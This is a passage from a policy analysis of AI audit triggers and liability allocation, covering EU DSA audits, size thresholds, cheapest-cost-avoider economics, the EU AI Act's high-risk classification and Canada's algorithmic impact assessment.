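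The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of people in the EU who use its search function at 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold. The audit duty applies only to that function. An auditor who checked it thoroughly might learn nothing about how OpenAI guards its unreleased models or uses them internally. The DSA therefore uses size to decide who must be audited, but the audit covers a service, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan would want it to cover the whole company.

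### What the platform audits found

The first round of DSA audits came out at the end of 2024. Auditors checked 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. KPMG counted negative reports for 18 of the 19. Both firms sell such audits, so they have an interest in showing that audits find problems.

Platforms choose and pay their own auditors, as developers will in Illinois, so eighteen negative reports are some evidence that auditors will criticize the companies that pay them. But KPMG's count combines adverse opinions, which auditors generally give for serious and widespread failures, with qualified opinions, which they give when a company complies apart from specific exceptions. A platform that failed a few obligations could therefore be counted with one that failed most of them.

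Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the news service MLex that a Commission official called the round of audits "by and large a success". The official said that auditors had worked diligently and many companies were already correcting problems, but that the Commission was watching for unhealthy developments in the audit market.

Outside researchers were less satisfied. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) urged auditors, regulators and civil society to push for better reports. It listed the benchmarks that platforms had set for their own compliance among the few useful disclosures. Publishing these benchmarks lets outsiders criticise them, but passing shows only that a platform met a standard it wrote itself. Illinois's audits of safety frameworks will have the same weakness.

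The second round followed in November 2025. KPMG studied the reports on 23 services and found that the rules on content moderation drew the most negative opinions. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) criticised X, formerly Twitter, for hiring a new auditor instead of working to implement the previous auditor's recommendations. This shows that a company can respond to a critical audit by replacing the auditor, though it doesn't prove that X wanted a more lenient one. A negative report may therefore achieve little unless the Commission acts on it.

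### What revenue, spending and users measure

Each measure of size is a proxy for a different kind of risk, and each misses different cases:

| Measure | What it tracks best | A case it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Harm from products that sell widely, and the ability to pay for an audit | A laboratory that spends $2 billion of investors' money a year and sells nothing |
| Research spending | The development of new and dangerous capabilities | A small firm that cheaply removes the safeguards from a downloaded model |
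| Number of users | Harm that spreads through a popular service, such as false information | A powerful model that its developer uses only internally |

The state laws don't cover a laboratory with no sales. This is their most troubling gap, since revenue may arrive years after a dangerous capability does. The federal FRONTIER Act would measure spending as well, but it wouldn't close the gap because it also sets a minimum revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would easily cover such a laboratory.

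A company's research spending indicates little about how many people its products reach. A company might do almost no research and still offer another firm's model to 100 million people. If the model gave them bad medical advice, the harm could be enormous, but a threshold based on research spending would not cover the company that offered it.

Counting users would cover that company but could miss a hiring vendor. If 700 employers each have ten recruiters who log in to the vendor's tool, it has 7,000 users, far below 45 million. The tool may score millions of applicants, but none of them uses it. To cover such a vendor, a law would have to count the people a system makes decisions about, which the vendor could estimate from the number of applications it scores.

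### Companies that stay small to avoid an audit

Any size threshold gives companies just below it a reason to stay there. The most relevant evidence comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls (the procedures that prevent fraud and errors in the accounts) and an outside auditor to report on them.

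Small companies complained about the cost, and from 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a "public float" below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares that insiders don't own. A company with 6 million such shares would be below the threshold at $12 a share, with a float of $72 million, and above it at $13, with a float of $78 million. The SEC looked at the float only once a year, on the last business day of the company's second financial quarter.

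Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, tested whether companies held their float down. Using 6,946 company-years of data, they compared companies below the threshold with companies with a market value of up to $150 million that were already subject to Section 404 and couldn't easily leave the regime. They then checked how the difference between the two groups had changed since 1999–2001, before the law.

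After the law, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely, relative to the comparison group, to have a float below $75 million a year later. Those with a float of at least $45 million, which were most at risk of crossing that threshold, cut investment by 3.3 per cent of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies and were more likely to pay cash out to shareholders. Exempt companies also seem to have tried to lower their share price before the test date. In a small sample of press releases, the proportion of bad news in the second quarter rose by about 29 percentage points relative to the comparison group.

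Gao and colleagues couldn't tell whether managers avoided audits to save shareholders money or to protect themselves from scrutiny. The motive matters for policy because companies that avoid audits to hide something most need to be audited.

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, examined how compliance affected companies that couldn't avoid it. Some companies had probably manipulated their 2004 float, so comparing those just above the threshold that year with those just below would have been unfair. Iliev instead used each company's 2002 float, from before it had any reason to manipulate the figure, to predict which side of the threshold it would fall on. In the sample of 301 companies, Section 404 made reported earnings more cautious, but it also imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. Gao and colleagues report that an earlier draft of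 the paper found that small companies' audit fees doubled in the first year.

Later research suggests that the avoidance faded. In *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, Dharmapala (2023) used company filings from 1993 to 2015 to compare the number of floats just below $75 million with the number a smooth curve would predict. There was no detectable excess before 2003. From 2003 to 2015 there were 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 expected, an excess of about 13 per cent. Nearly all of the excess came before 2010.

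Cheaper audits may explain the change. Regulators relaxed the audit standard in 2007, and *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reports that most respondents to a large SEC survey said this had cut their costs meaningfully. In 2010 Congress made the exemption permanent, which should have made staying small more valuable, yet the excess almost disappeared. Dharmapala warns, however, that companies might also fail to gather below a threshold because managing their float costs too much.

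Researchers disagree about how much harm the avoidance did. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2021), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found companies clustering below three size thresholds: $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. They concluded that companies did this mainly by borrowing instead of issuing shares, without changing their operations. If so, the $75 million threshold distorted how companies raised money but harmed the economy less than the investment cuts found by Gao and colleagues would suggest.

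### Whether AI companies would do the same

An AI developer would have much less reason to stay small than a company worth $75 million, for which a doubled audit fee was a serious expense. Even if an Illinois audit cost $5 million, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. Few companies would turn away customers to avoid that expense, especially when their investors expect rapid growth.

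Revenue is also harder to hold down than public float. A company could lower its float by depressing its share price for a few weeks, but revenue accumulates over a year. A developer just above the threshold might delay some sales from December to January, but it would have to delay more each year to stay below it.

Spending is easier to disguise, because a developer could divide its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one. They also expect evasion to be obvious when so few firms are at the frontier. That seems right for subsidiaries, but a developer that paid an independent partner to do some of its research would be harder to spot. Dharmapala's method of detecting evasion wouldn't work here because it needs data on thousands of companies, so regulators would have to examine the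 accounts of each developer near the threshold.

The incentive to stay below the size threshold would grow if audits had more serious consequences. Under the FRONTIER Act, the very largest developers would face an assessor whose findings could lead the government to suspend a model. A company just below that size might accept considerable inconvenience to stay there, even if the assessment were free.

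### Small firms that can cause large harm

A company of 30 people, too small for any plausible size threshold to cover, could train a specialised biology model that helps someone make a dangerous virus. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest developers might not be enough, and they admit that they have no "very good answer" for the rest. They maintain that the largest developers would still need special oversight, because the most advanced models would pose risks of their own.

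Size thresholds mainly limit costs for small companies, since a $500,000 audit would take 25 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $2 million. They also let a regulator with few experts concentrate on the companies where a failure would probably spread furthest. Small companies may still be unsafe, so a legislature can add other triggers for them.

Which companies a law covers depends heavily on how it combines the triggers. If a company must meet two tests before the heavier duties apply, as in the state laws, failing either one exempts it. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that a law could instead cover a company that meets any one of several tests. If the tests were $500 million in revenue from AI or $1 billion in annual research spending, the law would cover the laboratory with no sales because of its spending, and a company that sold a popular product built on someone else's model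 because of its revenue.

The biology company would still meet neither test. A law could cover it with a separate trigger based on what its model can do, and impose a cheaper requirement, such as a single outside evaluation before release. A yearly audit of the whole company would make little sense when it has only 30 people and one model.

An audit duty is unlikely to reach someone who secretly strips the safeguards from a downloaded model. For a world where many people could do serious damage this way, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models.

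## Who can prevent harm at the lowest cost

People who want to put duties on developers and those who want to put them on deployers often agree that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, but they disagree about who that is. A developer can correct a flaw once for every product built on its model, while a supermarket can cheaply check a hiring tool on its own applicants.

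The principle comes from the economics of accident law, where the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose a developer could prevent a $10,000 loss by spending $1,000, and an employer could prevent the same loss by spending $5,000. The developer will spend the $1,000 if the law makes it pay for the loss. If the employer is liable instead, it will spend $5,000 for the same protection, unless it can persuade the developer to do the work for less.

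Under the Learned Hand test, named after a US judge, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would prevent. For example, a company that skips a $1,000 precaution against a 10 per cent chance of a $50,000 loss is negligent, because the expected loss is $5,000. A court therefore needs to know the cost of the precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the loss. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed that courts instead identify the party best placed to compare the costs and act on the result, and make that party pay for accidents. The court then doesn't have to compare the costs itself. This suits AI in one respect, since a regulator rarely knows what it would cost to retrain a model. But often no single company in the chain is best placed both to compare the costs and to act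 on the result.

### Two hundred employers and one model

Suppose many employers use hiring tools built on the same model. Each employer's use of the tool causes an expected loss of $10,000 a year, including the losses to applicants. The developer can halve that loss with a fix that costs $300,000 a year. Each employer can also test the tool on its own applications for $2,000 a year, which removes 60 per cent of whatever loss remains. The figures are invented. The total yearly cost, counting both precautions and remaining losses, is:

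| Who acts | 200 deployers | 20 deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $2.0 million | $0.20 million |
| Developer only | $1.3 million | $0.40 million |
| Deployers only | $1.2 million | $0.12 million |
| Both | $1.1 million | $0.38 million |

With 200 deployers, the total cost is lowest when both sides act. The fix costs $300,000 and the tests cost $400,000. The fix cuts each deployer's loss to $5,000 and the test cuts it further to $2,000, which leaves $400,000 in losses and brings the total to $1.1 million. A regulator who looked for the single cheapest party would choose the deployers, and the total would be $100,000 higher. With 20 deployers, the regulator would be right to choose only them, because the fix would cost more than all the harm it could prevent.

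The number of deployers matters because the fix costs the same however many companies benefit from it, while the total cost of testing grows with each one. If no employer tests, the fix saves $5,000 per employer and pays for itself above 60 employers. If they all test, it saves only $2,000 per employer and pays for itself above 150. With 100 employers, the fix is worth buying only if they don't test, so the developer needs to know whether its customers test before it can decide.

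*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of stopping an AI agent from reproducing sensitive training data, which a developer can do more reliably than many agent builders with overlapping safeguards. Overlap between the upstream fix and the tests can also make the fix less worthwhile. The table assumes the tests are just as effective after the fix as before it. If the fix removed only faults that the tests would have caught anyway, doing both would cost $1.5 million with 200 deployers, and testing alone would be the better choice.

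### Giving both sides a reason to act

A rule that made one side pay for all the harm would give the other little reason to prevent it, even if everyone knew that both sides should act. Drawing on the economics of accident law, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party not exposed to the loss is likely to invest too little in prevention.

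If the 200 employers bear the whole loss, the developer gains nothing directly from the $300,000 fix. The fix would save each employer $2,000 and cost each $1,500 if they split the cost, but every employer would rather let the other 199 pay. The developer could instead add $1,500 to the price, if customers believed that the fix worked and couldn't easily switch to a cheaper model without it.

Deployers may also bear too little of the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that a deployer pays the full cost of checking a system but captures only a small part of the benefit, and that this gets worse when liability is weak. In the example, an employer that bears a quarter of the harm would save only $1,500 by spending $2,000 on tests, so it won't test. Testing saves it money only if it bears more than a third of the harm. After the upstream fix, that threshold rises to two-thirds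 because the tests have less harm left to prevent, so making the model safer can lead employers to stop testing.

One solution is to require reasonable care from both the employer and the developer, and make each pay only if it falls short. The employer has to test and the developer has to fix the model, whatever the other does. But Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* shows that under such rules a careful company doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it may do too much of the risky activity. An employer that tested its tool properly would pay nothing towards the remaining losses, and might use it for jobs where a manager reading the applications would do less harm. An auditor could confirm that the employer had run the tests without asking whether it should have used the tool for those jobs.

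### Companies that can't pay

Liability deters only companies that have the money to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets sells an AI agent that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 million in damage. A $100,000 precaution would remove the risk, and it is well worth taking because the expected damage is $500,000. But the start-up can lose only its $2 million, so its own expected loss is $20,000 and it has a financial reason to skip the precaution. Making the start-up liable therefore achieves almost nothing, even though it is the cheapest cost avoider.

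A legislature could require the precaution in advance and have someone check it. This is one of the better arguments for audits, because an auditor can find the missing precaution while the start-up can still afford to add it. A legislature could also make a richer company share the liability. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, proposes joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use a generative AI system and cause a single, indivisible harm. However, in 24 per cent of the study's records, the blame taken off the AI system went only to the victim, and joint liability would not help in those cases.

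*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours developer liability that is "strict, limited, and exclusive" for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Victims would not have to prove fault, the developer's payments would be capped, and nobody else in the chain would be liable. This is easier to insure than liability disputed among several companies. But if a developer's liability were capped at $1 billion, it would not have to pay for $9 billion of the harm from a $10 billion disaster, so it would have less financial reason to prevent one. Exclusive liability also removes deployers' financial reason to be careful, so it makes most sense for accidents they can do little to prevent.

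### Risks that a company can't see

A company that could prevent a harm cheaply may not know about it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note that the builders of a base model may not know how or why others will fine-tune it, and conclude that rules should target uses and the whole "risk chain" around each use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users may not know about limitations that others further up the chain have found.

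Some indirect evidence suggests that deployers recognise fewer of the risks than providers do. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies had already disclosed to US investors. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 58 per cent of the incidents in which they had provided the AI system, and before 24 per cent of those in which they had only deployed it. The gap doesn't prove that deployers were unaware of the risks, because they may have thought them too small to matter to investors or covered them with general warnings about product defects.

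In Calabresi's terms, the developer in the hiring example may be the cheapest party to make the correction but a poor choice to decide whether it is worthwhile, because the employers have the facts it needs. If each of the 200 employers could report its test results for $50, the reports would cost $10,000 in total and could lead to a fix that saves $100,000. This is the economic case for requiring deployers to report problems up the value chain, as the EU's AI Act will.

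### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A rule that binds one company can change what another does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how companies respond to each other's choices. The model covers a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts the developer's technology for a particular field, as the software firm did with the hiring tool.

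First, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. They then agree how to split the revenue. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety, and finally the specialist decides how much to add. Either can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, the developer brings safety to a level β₀ and the specialist raises it to β₁. Revenue is r × β₁, so safer products earn more, and the developer receives a share δ of it. The profits are:

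- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Because of the squared terms, each further improvement costs more than the last. Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25 to safety, bringing it to 0.50, and earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the level the market already reaches. The developer can now invest nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist does so because it still earns a profit of 0.0049. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49. Without the rule, the developer would not have gained by investing nothing, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25 and revenue would have halved.

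In this example, a minimum safety level between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and lower minimums in that range reduce it more. At 0.38, the developer still prefers to invest nothing, and safety drops by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before, so the minimum has no effect. At 0.50 or above, the minimum can't reduce safety, because the specialist has to reach at least the unregulated level.

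Laufer and colleagues prove that some such floor, just below the unregulated level, backfires whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of the investment, though they expect it to extend to similar cost curves. It also depends on several conditions that may not hold in practice. Customers must pay more for safety, or the developer would have no investment to withdraw. The specialist must be able to replace the developer's work, which it can't do if only the developer can retrain the model. The specialist must also obey the rule and have no better developer to switch to.

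The first of these conditions is doubtful for hiring, because the employer buys the tool but the harm falls on applicants. If employers won't pay for fairness, upstream companies will invest little in it, so a weak minimum standard can't reduce that investment by much. New York City's hiring law doesn't fit the model either, because it sets no minimum impact ratio. The model's result is a reason for caution about weak minimum standards for downstream companies, but not about every duty placed on them.

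Regulating both companies can work much better. In another of the paper's examples, the regulator requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1.0. With an equal split, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. The companies couldn't achieve this through a promise alone, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would profit by doing less than it had agreed. The rule makes the promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

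### A later model without the backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different conclusion using an economic model with one AI provider and several downstream firms. The provider chooses its safety investment first, then bargains with each firm over the fee for using its AI model. The firms decide how much safety work to add and compete for customers. Under these assumptions, a minimum standard for either the provider or the firms never lowers total safety investment. When the provider invests more, the firms cut back, but by no more than the provider adds.

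Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargain probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer has already secured its share of the revenue when it decides to cut corners, but in Tsoy's the provider still has to negotiate its fee. Firms will pay less for an AI model if they must do more of the safety work themselves.

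Tsoy also finds that the provider may invest too little, because the fees don't fully compensate it for the benefit to the firms. The return on its investment grows with the number of firms, as in the example of the 200 employers, and if there are enough firms, the provider may do all the safety work. It invests more if it charges a subscription than if it charges by the amount of text processed. Very strict standards could drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using the model.

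These results apply to ordinary errors such as bad advice, since Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which New York City's experience makes hard to accept. Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies. Together they suggest that legislators should be wary of setting a low minimum for integrators or deployers alone, but they don't show how large the danger is.

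### Steel, brakes and general-purpose models

Under the general rule in US law, a component supplier is liable for harm from the finished product if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the product and the fitting made the product defective. A company that supplies good steel usually isn't liable for a badly designed ladder. To prevent the harm, it would have to inspect every customer's design, while the ladder maker has to check only its own.

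*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) applies this body of law to AI, with lowest cost as one factor among several. It recommends that courts consider the companies' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context in which the system operates, whether the supplier should have foreseen the use, and how much each company contributed to the harm.

Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports a discussion in Singapore among people from industry, government and academia about whether a model developer is more like a steel company or a brake maker. If models are interchangeable commodities, like steel, developers should have limited liability for particular uses. If developers make important design choices that only they understand, they are closer to makers of components such as brakes and should have more liability. Open access to a model's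 details could reduce the developer's liability, because customers could then find the flaws themselves.

Most general-purpose models seem closer to brakes than to steel, since developers decide what data to use and how a model should respond. But a brake maker usually has a specification for what the brake must do, and a general-purpose model has nothing comparable for hiring. A court might therefore struggle to decide whether low scores for applicants with career breaks are a defect in the model or the result of using it for the wrong task. The case against the developer would be stronger if it had advertised the model for recruitment or helped the software firm tune it.

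The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use a product and whether it can keep learning after release.

Suppose hospital software built on a general-purpose model recommends the wrong dose and a patient is injured. If a defect in the model made the software defective, the patient can claim against both the software company and the model's developer. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the software company's design or instructions. The patient doesn't have to work out which company could have prevented the error most cheaply, because the two companies can argue about that afterwards. The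 directive covers death, injury and certain damage to property and data, but not discrimination by itself, so the rejected applicant has no claim under it.

### What incident records can show

To determine who can prevent harm at the lowest cost, researchers would need records that trace each incident to a stage of the AI value chain. They would also need to know who else could have caught the fault, what that would have cost, and how many other companies had the same problem, because a flaw that comes from the developer's training data may still be cheaper for an employer to detect.

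Public databases are a poor guide to where the fault arose in an AI failure. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mostly from news reports. In almost 45 per cent, the developer and deployer were the same organisation, so there was no need to choose between them. In 9.4 per cent neither was known, and most of those cases involved deepfakes. These figures identify who was involved, but press reports seldom contain enough technical detail to locate the fault. The entries are also not a representative sample of AI failures.

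Allmendinger and colleagues used a larger set of 9,001 incidents and identified the provider and deployer separately. They could match 1,901 incidents to companies' financial filings. Including the makers of components, such as a general-purpose model inside another company's product, added only 53 incidents. This may be because model developers seldom contribute to harm in other companies' products, but it is at least as likely that reporters name the product without learning which model it uses.

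The closest thing to an analysis by stage is Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*. They studied 150 failures with documented root causes, in systems that combine a model with other components:

| Where the failure began | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Retrieval (finding documents for the model to use) | 25.3% |
| Generation (the model's own output) | 20.7% |
| Tools | 19.3% |
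| Orchestration (coordinating the steps) | 18.7% |
| Integration (passing data between components) | 16.0% |

Almost four-fifths of the failures began outside the model's output, mostly in parts that an integrator would normally choose or assemble. Bad documents from the retrieval system also caused some of the generation failures. In one case, a company's routine update changed how its system indexed documents, and the model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material for nine days before a user complained. The model's developer could hardly have prevented that, but the company running the system could have checked the documents' quality before the model used them.

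Paul and Nandy also tested precautions by introducing faults into a six-component system. Quality checks between components caught 73 per cent of the failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A regulator would need this kind of figure to replace the invented 60 per cent in the hiring example, although this one comes from a single test system and doesn't come with a dollar cost for the checks.

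The study supports placing duties on integrators for everyday reliability, but it can't settle the wider question. Its sample is small, and 97 of the incidents come from open-source projects. It includes only systems with at least two interacting components, which makes failures between components more likely to appear. It also provides little evidence on discrimination or catastrophic misuse, where the model may matter far more.

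Better records are possible. Richards and colleagues describe a study of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, in which the researcher identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. The researcher could draw on public reports by official investigators, which don't exist for most AI incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that schemes for classifying the causes of AI incidents exist, but that nobody has applied one across the whole AI Incident Database. The paper proposes a standard reporting template that would include causal factors.

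Companies have much of the missing information, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers have poor incentives to share what they find. Under a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers would be expected to send the authorities a root-cause analysis of each serious incident. The AI Act doesn't require these analyses to be public, so outside researchers may still be unable to compare causes across the value chain unless the authorities publish them.

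## Triggering audits by what the system is used for

Supporters of use-based triggers think the law should list the uses where mistakes do serious damage, and put its heavier duties on every system built for one of them, regardless of the underlying model. They reason that even without good incident records, a regulator knows that a hiring tool can keep someone from getting a job, or that a wrong credit score can keep someone from getting a mortgage.

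One advantage of triggering audits by use is that the auditor knows what to look for. Wang and colleagues point out that tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all inform decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency. An evaluator can set aside past cases with known outcomes, run the tool on them and count its mistakes. A second evaluator with the same data should get the same result. It is harder to know what to check in a general-purpose model, which can write children's stories, draft legal documents and suggest computer code. A rule for the model has to ignore the differences between these uses, which is why Wang and colleagues expect such rules to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

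Existing law usually defines the protected interest too. Employers already can't legally reject applicants for being women, so legislators who list hiring as a use that triggers an audit don't have to decide what counts as harm, and the auditor knows which groups to compare. Some industry groups also accept this approach. NTIA recorded that SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, wanted audits to focus on uses such as "hiring, lending, insurance underwriting, and education admissions".

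The list also stays the same when models improve. A tool that ranks applicants is a hiring tool whichever model it runs on, and its vendor can tell from how it markets the tool that the law applies. The drawback is that vendors have the same duties no matter how often their tools make mistakes.

### How the EU decides what is high-risk

The EU's AI Act is the most complete example of a law that classifies AI systems by their use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces the Act's risk levels to an "abstract risk assessment", in which legislators judged whole categories of system in advance. The risk of a particular tool affects its classification mainly when the provider claims an exemption. Legislators banned some uses, including most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work. A system can qualify as "high-risk", the next level down, in two ways.

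One route to high-risk status covers AI in products that already have safety rules. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current test. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an outside body to check the product. For example, if an insulin pump uses AI to set the dose and the rules on medical devices require an outside check of the pump, the dosing software is high-risk. Software that only adjusts the brightness of the pump's screen normally isn't.

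In July 2026 the European Union narrowed this route. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or better performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Legislators also moved machinery to a separate regime. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028.

The other route, Annex III, is a list of uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give its eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named within each area count. For example, the list includes software that scores a person's creditworthiness but not software that scores a company's.

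The provider has to classify the system before it goes on sale, according to the purpose described in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Adding a human reviewer or splitting the system into parts doesn't take it off the list. Suppose one module extracts facts from CVs, another scores them, and an agent emails the unsuccessful applicants. Under the European Commission's draft, the three would count as a single system if they work together to select candidates.

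A listed system can still escape if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. It has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result.
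- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Providers can't use the exemption for a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates them using their personal data. A provider that uses the exemption for any other system must document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to the authorities if they ask.

### The hiring tool under the EU test

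The software firm's tool infers a score from each application, so it is an AI system. It isn't part of a regulated product, so it can be high-risk only under Annex III. It closely resembles one of the high-risk examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a system that scores applicants' answers and ranks the applicants to determine who gets an interview.

The firm would have little chance of an exemption, because the score materially influences who gets through and the tool probably profiles applicants as well. Telling customers to have a manager read every application wouldn't change this, because recruiters in the Commission's examples can also overrule the software. This makes the EU trigger harder to avoid than New York City's, which depends on how much weight the employer gives the score.

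The European Commission would exempt recruitment software that schedules interviews, confirms a lawyer's bar membership, or organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search. It treats a background-checking tool that gives each applicant a risk score as high-risk. A tool that helps applicants rewrite their own CVs is outside the list altogether, since the employer doesn't control it.

The CV database and the ranking tool could be hard to tell apart in practice. If a recruiter searches 1,000 CVs for "warehouse experience" and reads only the first 20 results, the order of the results determines which candidates the recruiter considers. A vendor that sorts results by fit is probably selling a ranking tool, even if it calls the product a database.

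### Why high-risk rarely means an outside audit

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of a high-risk hiring tool assesses it through a procedure called internal control, with no outside body involved. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool complies, and verifies that it designed and developed the tool as the documentation describes. The provider has to repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool, but does not have to repeat it every year.

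The provider also has considerable freedom to choose the standard it must meet. The Act, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance and remaining risk that is "judged to be acceptable", but it gives no figure for either. The software firm could decide that an impact ratio of 0.75 between women and men is good enough, measure 0.77, and pass its own assessment. A regulator or court might later disagree, and technical standards may eventually leave less room for choice, but nobody outside the firm has to check the figure before the tool goes on sale.

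The Act does require a "notified body", an independent organisation designated to assess products, for some systems:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, where the provider has fully applied official EU standards or specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system, where those standards are missing or the provider hasn't fully applied them | A notified body |
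| System in any of the other seven areas, such as hiring, credit or education | The provider |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires |

For biometric systems, an outside check substitutes for official standards, so it may become less common as Europe's standards bodies finish their work. If a police, immigration or asylum authority will use the system, a public regulator acts as the notified body. A notified body that finds a system compliant issues a certificate. The European Commission's *Annex 7* requires the certificate to contain the information needed to check the system while it is in use.

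The product-safety route adds fewer outside checks than it seems to. The European Union clarified in July 2026 that including high-risk AI in a product doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to hire a notified body. If the law on that product lets manufacturers who follow official standards assess themselves, they can still do so as long as they also follow standards covering the AI requirements.

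New York City therefore requires an independent audit of a hiring tool that the EU lets its maker assess, although the EU's requirements cover much more. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without new legislation, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Since the rules for hiring tools don't apply until December 2027, there is no record yet of how well internal control works.

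An assessment before sale also can't show what an employer will do with the tool. In *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) worked with an external auditor to assess a recruitment tool at a large public-sector organisation. They mapped the decision step by step, from the information received to the final choice, including the vendor's software and the employer's procedures. An assessor can use such a map to compare the tool's intended use with its actual use and to trace how a bias affects later steps. The paper evaluates the method more than the tool, so it doesn't establish how often actual use differs from intended use. But it shows that an outsider can examine the vendor's and the employer's parts in one assessment, which internal control doesn't require.

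### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government grades systems instead of sorting them into high-risk and the rest. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a visa. It doesn't apply to private companies, so the supermarket would have no duties under it.

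Before a department starts using a system, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the technology, the data and the people affected. Answers that indicate more risk earn more points. The tool converts the total into a percentage of the maximum and assigns one of four levels: Level I up to 25 per cent, Level II up to 50, Level III up to 75, and Level IV above that. A separate set of questions gives points for precautions, such as testing for bias. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of those points, the tool reduces its risk score by 15 per cent.

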